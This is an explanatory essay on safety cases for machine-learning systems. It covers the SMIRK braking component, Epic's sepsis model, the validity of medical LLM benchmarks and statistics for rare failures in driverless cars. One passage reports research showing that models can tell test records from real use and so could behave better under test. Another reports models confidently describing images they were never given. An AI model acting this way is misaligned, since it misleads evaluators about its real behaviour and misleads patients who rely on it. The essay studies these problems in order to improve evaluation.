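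Tests of the whole system didn't reveal the problem. The team ran 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes, then repeated them all with small random changes. SMIRK started braking for every pedestrian and never for a shape. But only four of the 25 pedestrian encounters involved the construction worker, which made eight tests with the repeats. If SMIRK failed to brake for him one time in eleven, it would still pass all eight tests nearly half the time.

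In two of the original 25 encounters, the car braked but still hit the pedestrian. In one, it slowed from 11 metres per second to 3.11 before the collision. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), and the car hit her at 15.99. By Gauerhof and colleagues' figure, even comfortable braking would have slowed the car by about 20 km/h in the roughly one second available. Borg and colleagues don't explain why full braking slowed it so little. Both encounters counted as passes because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent.

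### Where the 93% came from

The 93% figure comes from the AMLAS guidance, where it is an example of a possible performance requirement. Hawkins and colleagues state that their examples are only for clarification. Borg and colleagues adopted the number and then checked, first in a feasibility study and later in system tests, that it worked for SMIRK. These checks show that the component can reach 93%, but not that 93% is enough, because nobody calculated how many people a car with that score would hit.

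The rule about consecutive images is also borrowed. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote it for a camera that takes 30 images per second, so five images cover a sixth of a second. SMIRK processes ten images per second, so five images cover half a second and the rule allows a gap three times as long. A car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres in half a second.

An example with invented numbers shows how to derive a required score from a tolerable risk. Suppose a regulator tolerates one pedestrian struck for every 10 million km of driving, and a pedestrian gets into a car's path once every 100,000 km. Then 1% of these encounters may end in a collision. Assume also that braking in time always prevents the collision. By the formula used for the two hospitals, the system may fail in 10% of encounters if drivers prevent the collision in 90% of those failures, but in only 2% if drivers have grown complacent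 and prevent it in 50%.

The limit per encounter then has to become a limit per image. Suppose the system fails whenever it misses the pedestrian in two or more of five images. If it misses a share *q* of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ − 5*q*(1 − *q*)⁴.

With *q* at 7%, this comes to 4.2%. SMIRK's limit would be comfortable with attentive drivers and more than twice too lax with complacent ones, for whom *q* would have to be about 4.7% or less. Misses that come in runs, as SMIRK's do, would require a still lower figure. The calculation needs data on traffic, drivers and the tolerable number of collisions, none of which a test of the model can provide. (How regulators settle the last of these is a separate problem.)

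### Attackers and untested groups

Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority because they followed a draft of ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even though a vehicle's parts work as designed. The draft covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. That limit is defensible for a demonstration in a simulator, but attacks still matter to safety. Hawkins and colleagues say that security belongs among the safety requirements when it affects how dangerous the model's output can be, and an attack that hides a pedestrian from the camera clearly has that effect. Borg and colleagues see good reasons to treat safety and security together in cars, and planned to study such attacks on SMIRK.

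They rated fairness as high priority, but the simulator's catalogue only let them compare figures by gender and age. They couldn't test for differences by disability, for example. All the children were boys and all the road workers were men, so the tests gave no information about girls or about women in work clothes.

Even the comparison between men and women is hard to interpret. In the final test, the only man was a construction worker and the only woman a businesswoman, so the filter's failure could be due to clothing or gender. An earlier test by the developers, with a man and a woman in ordinary clothes, suggests clothing, because with the filter on the component missed the man 109 times and the woman 102 times. The earlier test also makes the whole system look better than it is. The component missed only 0.31% of pedestrians within 50 metres, a tenth of the rate in the final test. The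 road, weather and scenarios were the same in both tests, and the main difference was the pedestrians.

SMIRK's safety case therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that, in one simulator under ideal conditions, the component meets most of its stated limits on average, including for figures absent from its training data. The case doesn't show that the limits are strict enough, and it explicitly assumes that the inherited safety requirements are correct. The evidence for those requirements is a hazard workshop and a formal review by project members. The case also doesn't cover real roads, and Borg and colleagues insist that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of what each partner had contributed. Still, if a company had published only a summary, outsiders would have had no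 way to notice the 3% limit or the construction worker.

### Deriving the number from risk

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) argue in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that engineers should set a safety threshold for the whole system and give each component an appropriate share of it. They also describe a case, much like Leveson's reactor, that no threshold on a model's errors would catch. A lane-keeping program perfectly measures the distance to an old lane marking that roadworkers have removed but that is still faintly visible, so the car leaves its lane.

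The York group has since described the steps from risk to score in more detail in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), using the example of a driverless car that must obey stop signs. The first step is to decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that figure by the number of signs the car meets in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the car's decision rule determine how many images of each sign the program has to get right, and the car's speed and brakes determine how early it has to do so. The resulting requirement is to detect a sign correctly in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it, with a false detection in fewer than 1% of images.

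This is the right kind of reasoning, but the example is only an illustration. Paterson and colleagues don't give the number of tolerable misses or the number of signs, so readers can't check that the steps lead to 95%. They then replace the separate limits with a single score for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines missed signs, false detections and box placement. An improvement in one can therefore hide a decline in another, although they say developers must show that the score still satisfies the separate limits. The original AMLAS guidance warned against relying too heavily on a single measure.

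Other groups have worked on the probabilities. Paterson and colleagues describe a safety case template by Dong and colleagues that uses fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers can use a fault tree to estimate how much a failure of the machine-learning component adds to the chance of an accident. Paterson and colleagues criticize the template for not explaining how to connect these probabilities to model development. Si, Krini and colleagues construct reliability functions specifically for pedestrian detection, because the usual quality measures in computer vision don't account for safety. Paterson and colleagues still list the choice of precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question, four years after the first version of their method.

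## Validity: whether a test score describes the system in use

SMIRK did well in its earlier test but not with the new pedestrians in the final one. A good result like the first lacks external validity, because it doesn't hold beyond the people, places and conditions of the test. A test lacks construct validity if it measures the wrong thing. For instance, a medical exam may partly measure skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

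### Epic's sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which sells a real counterpart to the invented sepsis alert. Its model rates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

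In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 27,697 of the university's own patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Alerts are most likely to help patients with sepsis whose doctors have not given antibiotics in time, and the model flagged 183 of these patients, or about one for every 38 patients with an alert.

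Epic's figures were higher mainly because of the diagnoses it graded the model against. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by predicting sepsis after a doctor had ordered them, which tells the doctor nothing new. The Michigan team discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. His point is fair, but a ward needs warnings about patients whose sepsis its staff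 have missed.

The model's performance also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external evaluations of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

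The revised model that Epic released in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients, is much better than the earlier one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

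| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | Caught, as a share of all sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The last column follows from the one before it. The model can't reliably score a patient in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having one. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing models, but the model can't warn anyone about those patients, so at Michigan it caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all sepsis cases. A safety case that quoted 60% would leave out the other 30% of cases. The thresholds don't transfer either. If Michigan had used Emory's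 threshold of 37, the model would have caught even fewer cases.

The reference answers remain a problem because Wong and colleagues could count a patient as having sepsis only if the staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the staff missed a patient's sepsis and the model raised no alert, the analysis would count the model as correct.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show that the model's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined. They ran the revised model on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group, with its scores hidden from clinicians, and graded the same scores against three established definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 by the definition designed for public-health surveillance, 0.89 by the one most common in research and 0.94 by the one used in US hospital quality reports.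 The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

The mix of patients made an even larger difference. Under the research definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 for all patients to 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Patient mix may also explain part of the gap between the four health systems in the table. The median stay was about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, which had the highest AUROCs, and about a day at the other two.

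Epic counted 731 hospitals using the revised model in August 2025 and more than 100 organisations still using the original. Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts improved patient outcomes.

### Right answers without the right ability

Developers of general-purpose language models mostly report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. More than a fifth had no definition of what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions for the rest were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from whatever dataset was available. Only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty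 estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

Reusing questions from a convenient source can make a benchmark score misleading. For example, questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on them wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

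The problem is more serious in medical benchmarks with images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models diagnostic questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with and without the accompanying pictures. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with them and 67.6% without. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it, when guessing would give 20%. Memorised questions and familiar pairings of question and answer are likely reasons. When the researchers replaced the pictures in 40 questions so that a different option became correct, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read.

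Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it cannot process images, it would be useless in a clinic. The researchers also asked leading models about images without supplying them, and on average the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could diagnose melanoma instead of reporting an error, and a high benchmark score would not reveal this risk.

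Text-only exams have similar weaknesses. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 68 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". The medical content stayed the same, but the accuracy of six models fell by 9 to 38 percentage points. No people took the altered test, so it is hard to know how much of the drop came from the new option being awkward. Still, the two models built for step-by-step reasoning lost the least, which suggests that the others relied more on familiar patterns.

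A test can also leak into the training data, as with the tumour detector tested on scans it had learned from. Suppose a model can solve 70% of new problems but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 20% + (80% × 70%) = 76%, and would pass a 75% requirement even though it solves only 70% of new problems. Leakage is hard to rule out with language models because they learn from much of the public internet, where the benchmarks are also published. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for a widely used programming benchmark, partly because of leakage, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. After an audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

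Broken tasks, such as those nobody can solve, usually lower a model's score. This is a safety problem because some safety cases rest on the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and a test full of such tasks can make the model look weaker than it is.

### Patients who don't talk like exam questions

Exam questions list the relevant symptoms in a sensible order, but real patients leave things out, contradict themselves and bring up things that don't matter. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave seven models 240 cases, first as tidy summaries and then with complications such as irrelevant detail, emotional language or a patient who denies the obvious. Five of the seven models identified the most urgent problem in 39 out of 40 tidy cases. The models differed far more once patients contradicted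 the evidence, for example by denying that they drank when their blood tests pointed to alcohol. GPT-5 then abandoned 27% of the judgements it had got right on the tidy version, compared with 6% for DeepSeek.

One model, compressed to run on cheaper hardware, appeared very steady, abandoning only 5%. But it picked up so little of what the patients said that the complications had little to disturb. Anyone choosing a model by steadiness alone might have chosen it. Shen and colleagues used their own measure of how much a model picks up, and each complication had only about 40 cases, so their results are more useful as a warning than for ranking models.

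The format of a test's answers can matter as much as the format of its questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of ChatGPT that gives health advice to the public. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the system advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department. However, the 64 responses came from only four written cases, which the researchers varied by details such as the patient's race and sex. The cases covered two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors involved one of them, a worsening asthma attack. In a separate set of 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke, the system never underestimated the urgency.

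Ramaswamy and colleagues had required the system to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four cases. With the original format, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses. When the patient wrote naturally and the model answered in its own words, the figure rose to 50%, though all of those errors were advice to see a doctor the same day. When the patient wrote naturally but the model had to choose a letter, it was 21%.

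An earlier experiment with their own asthma case showed the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Free answers are hard to grade partly because they often depend on something the patient should check first, yet the grader must place them on a four-point scale. The reference answers were also open to dispute. When a clinician reviewed 15 of the most contested responses, the clinician's own judgement fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six.

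Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't overturn the 52% figure. But they mean that a developer can't cite 17% or 50% in a safety case without first showing which format is closer to how people will use the product.

### Simulated patients and real users

Simulated patients, played by a second language model, let developers test long conversations cheaply and are good at exposing weaknesses. In *VeriSim* (2026), models' diagnostic accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 22 percentage points when the simulated patients communicated badly. A small medical model dropped from 64.2% to 41.8%. Human evaluators rated the simulated conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism.

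However, looking realistic to an evaluator is a fairly weak test. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared simulated patients with human actors in consultations about breathing problems. Most of the simulated patients stuck more closely to the doctor's wording and hesitated less than the actors did. A patient who follows every question closely probably makes the doctor's job easier. *DischargeBench* (2026) simulates patients learning how to look after themselves when they leave hospital. It excludes people with psychiatric or cognitive conditions, and nobody has yet checked it against real conversations, so the paper suggests using it only as a screening step before tests with real patients. *MedPI* (2026) likewise recommends its simulator for finding failures and advises against using it to endorse a model for clinical use.

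Engineers can investigate a failure in simulation, even if some failures turn out to be caused by the simulator. A pass is much less informative until someone has compared simulated and real results on the same cases. For a braking system like SMIRK, engineers would repeat some of the simulated encounters on a test track with dummies, and check that the car avoids hitting them in the same cases and stops at about the same distance.

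A model may also recognise an artificial test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89. A model could therefore in principle behave better under test than after release, although they didn't measure whether any did.

The clearest evidence that a model's test score can fail to predict how well people do when they use it is a randomised study led by the University of Oxford, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group could use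 any other source.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

The people with a language model did no better than the control group on either question. Neither simulated patients nor standard medical benchmarks predicted these failures. Ramaswamy and colleagues say controlled studies of real users suggest that people under-report their symptoms and misapply even correct advice. A test that gives the model the whole scenario doesn't measure how people report symptoms or apply advice.

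The Oxford participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain may describe it in more detail or in less. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for what a user has left out. Testing this would take another experiment with people, and such experiments are still uncommon. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, notes that research on symptom checking has relied largely on what people say they would do and has seldom observed what they did.

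### When a ranking is enough

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that an imperfect test may still show which of two systems is better, just as a thermometer that reads three degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. Two findings support this. Gu and colleagues removed many of the shortcuts and found that newer models still outperformed older ones, though the gains were modest. Epic's revised model beat the original on every measure at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites.

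A ranking is enough when the hospital only has to choose which system to use and has good reason to think that one of them is already acceptable. If a ward has run safely for years with an old alert, and a new one misses fewer of the same patients without raising more false alarms, the hospital can switch without knowing the exact miss rate of either. It must still assume that nurses will treat the new alerts as they treated the old ones.

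The thermometer comparison also assumes that the test's faults affect both systems equally, which is often false. A text-only model ranked first on the chest X-ray benchmark. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of six models in the original format and the second least accurate when patients wrote naturally and the models answered freely. With only 60 cases, some of the change in ranking may be due to chance, but a buyer who relied on the first ranking could easily have chosen badly.

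Most safety claims need more than a ranking because they are about whether a risk is low enough. The revised Epic model is clearly better than its predecessor, but at Michigan it still caught only 42% of sepsis cases at the threshold the researchers used. Whether that is acceptable depends on what nurses and doctors catch without it.

### What a safety case has to add to the score

NIST advises developers to pair every accuracy figure with a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use, along with details of the test method. For a sepsis alert, the safety case could compare the test patients with the hospital's own by age, illness, route of admission and how soon they have a blood count. It should also list everyone the analysis excluded and say what happens to such patients on the ward. The reference answers need the same treatment, including who decided which patients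 had sepsis and how far the score moves under another reasonable definition. (Whether the test included enough patients to support the percentage is a separate question.)

The next step is a test by people who didn't build the system, on patients it hasn't seen. Dutta and colleagues' silent trial is a good example, because the hospitals could measure the model's errors before any clinician acted on its scores. But the result applies only to those hospitals, because they had trained the model on their own records. Another hospital would have to repeat the trial, choose its own threshold and check again later in case performance drifts. Wong and colleagues also recommend local validation, and the range of thresholds in their study, from 14 to 37, is a strong argument for it.

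Neither step involves anyone using the system, so the safety case also needs a test of the whole workflow. For the sepsis alert, that test is the ward trial described earlier. For a medical chatbot, members of the public would describe symptoms in their own words, and researchers would count how many of those who need an emergency department decide to go to one. The trial should include ordinary mishaps, such as a photograph that fails to upload.

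All this costs far more than running a benchmark, and a small hospital may not be able to afford it. The hospital could then claim only that the alert is safe for adult patients who have had a blood count, and require nurses to screen all other adults as they did before.

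## How much testing supports a claim about rare failures

A test can measure the right thing under the right conditions and still be too small. A system that failed to brake for the construction worker 31% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all eight of SMIRK's tests with him. Claims about rarer failures need far larger tests, and claims about fatal crashes may need more data than a developer can collect before release.

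### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of trials, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The confidence bound is the worst failure rate still compatible with that clean record. At the usual 95% confidence, it is the value of *p* for which the chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

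When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. (A claim about one group of people needs that many trials from that group alone.)

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover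 that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same claim about injuries needs only about 4 million miles without an injury.

These distances are minimums because they assume a perfect record. A single death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if the cars' death rate were close to the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others based their multi-billion-mile estimates on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million, which comes from the formula above. The multi-billion-mile estimates also assume that the cars are roughly as dangerous as human drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance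 Data* (2020) points out that detecting a large difference between two crash rates takes fewer miles than detecting a small one.

### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 simulated tests, made up of 300 scenes with ten trivial variations each. If the car handles all ten variations of a scene the same way, the developer has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. Trials on the road can also lack independence, because every car in a fleet runs the same software and a situation that causes one car to fail will probably cause the others to fail.

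External validity matters here too, since ten million miles in Phoenix are little evidence of how safely a car drives in snow. The test results also apply only if the system stays the same, and driverless cars keep changing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that a fatal failure would force the company to redesign the car, which could make the earlier data obsolete. On a strict view, every software update sets *n* back to zero. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial defence: if a simple safety subsystem that doesn't change provides most of the protection, the failure rate of the whole car may stay roughly constant while the software around it improves. The developer then has to show that the subsystem does provide most of the protection.

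### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three ignores everything engineers knew before the test, so a simple switch and a neural network need the same 3,000 trials. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would take that knowledge into account, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify such a detailed opinion. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those made-up probabilities.

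In conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Littlewood, Bishop, Zhao and others have developed, the assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is at or below some engineering target *ε*. Many prior distributions are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim.

Take the interlock on the factory robot's cage. The factory wants to claim that the switch fails in no more than 1 of every 1,000 door openings. After analysing the design, its engineers are 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The method assumes the worst about the remaining 10%, which is that the true rate is just above the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. (A much worse switch would soon give itself away in testing.) Now the switch works 1,000 times in a row. A switch that just meets the target has a 99% chance of doing this, and one at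 the limit has a 37% chance. The confidence in the claim becomes

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.37) = 96%.

In general, for a claimed limit *p* and *n* trials without a failure, the confidence is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The next table shows how much testing it takes to reach 95% confidence. For the cars, the claim is that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and the engineering target is one hundredth of the human rate.

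| Confidence in the target before testing | Door openings without a failure | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 755 | 69 million |
| 50% | 2,973 | 273 million |
| 10% | 5,191 | 476 million |
| Rule of three | 2,995 | 275 million |

The 69 and 476 million are from Zhao and colleagues, and the other results follow from the same formulas. An assessor who starts at about 50% confidence saves almost no testing compared with the rule of three, and a more sceptical one has to do more. One who starts at 95% would need no testing. The method's main assumption is therefore that the starting confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations or on the verification of simple safety subsystems. That is plausible for a switch but harder for a neural network. SMIRK's system tests missed the filter's failure, which is a reason to be careful with simulations. Testing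 also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering target in the starting statement, however many miles are driven.

The basic method assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate, although *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends it to correlated trials. Test results can provide much less evidence when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven safely in a city through the winter and now has to drive there in summer. Even if the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Their calculation assumes that the software hasn't changed.

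Poor records can also make a safety assessment too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides when to intervene in a car's driving. If the log shows that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened unnecessarily, even an assessor who tries to allow for the missing information can be dangerously optimistic. They also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release cars in stages. A small fleet would build up enough evidence to justify a larger one, so that few people face the risk while there is little evidence.

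### What the largest fleet shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers over the first 56.7 million of those miles. It found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Waymo's own summary also reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. An earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, and the newest figure is 82%, so the estimate has changed little while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

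These are a company's studies of its own product. The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). The institute still depended on Waymo for the mileage, because US regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles.

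The hardest part was deciding which crashes to count, because driverless-car companies must report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often don't call the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 64 of 372 driverless Waymo crashes, including those they were unsure about. At the human rate, there would have been about 203. For Waymo to be no better than human drivers, the researchers would have had to wrongly discard 139 of the other 308 crashes (45%), which seems unlikely. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the discarded crashes. If the same share applied to Waymo and all of those crashes belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would still be 44% lower than the human rate.

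None of this applies to other companies. Cruise, a former competitor, had 41 comparable driverless crashes in the same period but never released enough mileage data for the institute to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but it compares the mix of crash types, which can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

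### How to build a human baseline

Researchers calculate a human crash rate by dividing the number of crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same place. The result depends on how they handle unreported crashes, which roads they include and how finely they match the area.

In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human baseline of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute uses 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the police figure by almost half. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. That adjustment can be large. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, reports that the company's commercial service in San Francisco drove in places with a baseline more than 30% above the county's. The institute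 made neither adjustment, and its San Francisco area includes Oakland and other nearby places. These differences may explain why it found only a 35% reduction in crashes there, compared with 76% in Phoenix.

The general conclusion still holds against a harsher baseline, but the reduction is smaller. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's newest reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%. Against the institute's baseline for all cities, 1.49 per million miles, it falls to 55%. This last comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that the institute would have left out. Waymo's claim that at least 841 people avoided injury is more sensitive to the choice of baseline, because it is the difference between the baseline and the actual number of crashes. Dropping the correction alone reduces it to roughly 510.

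Comparing insurance claims avoids the problem of police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving the newest cars, which have more safety equipment. Researchers can also compare robotaxis with people who do the same job, as *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did with Uber drivers in San Francisco.

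Two objections remain whichever records researchers use. First, nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. This is a benefit in one sense, but it isn't better driving, and robotaxis could cancel it by adding traffic. Second, the human average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating that average doesn't make a car "safe".

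### Which outcomes have enough data

Waymo's newest figures imply roughly these numbers of crashes over 271.3 million miles:

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even for serious injuries, a count of three is compatible with a reduction of 85% to 99%, if the baseline is right. Waymo leaves out crashes for which it hasn't yet obtained a police report, but five additional serious-injury crashes would still leave a reduction of 86%.

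More miles have clearly reduced the uncertainty. In the institute's smaller sample, Waymo had one crash involving a pedestrian and three involving cyclists. The cyclist result was compatible with a crash rate anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

There is less data for single cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious injuries for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate in Los Angeles at 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin the limit is 0.14 and the human rate is 0.17. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles, the limit is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22, so the record there doesn't yet show that Waymo is safer than human drivers.

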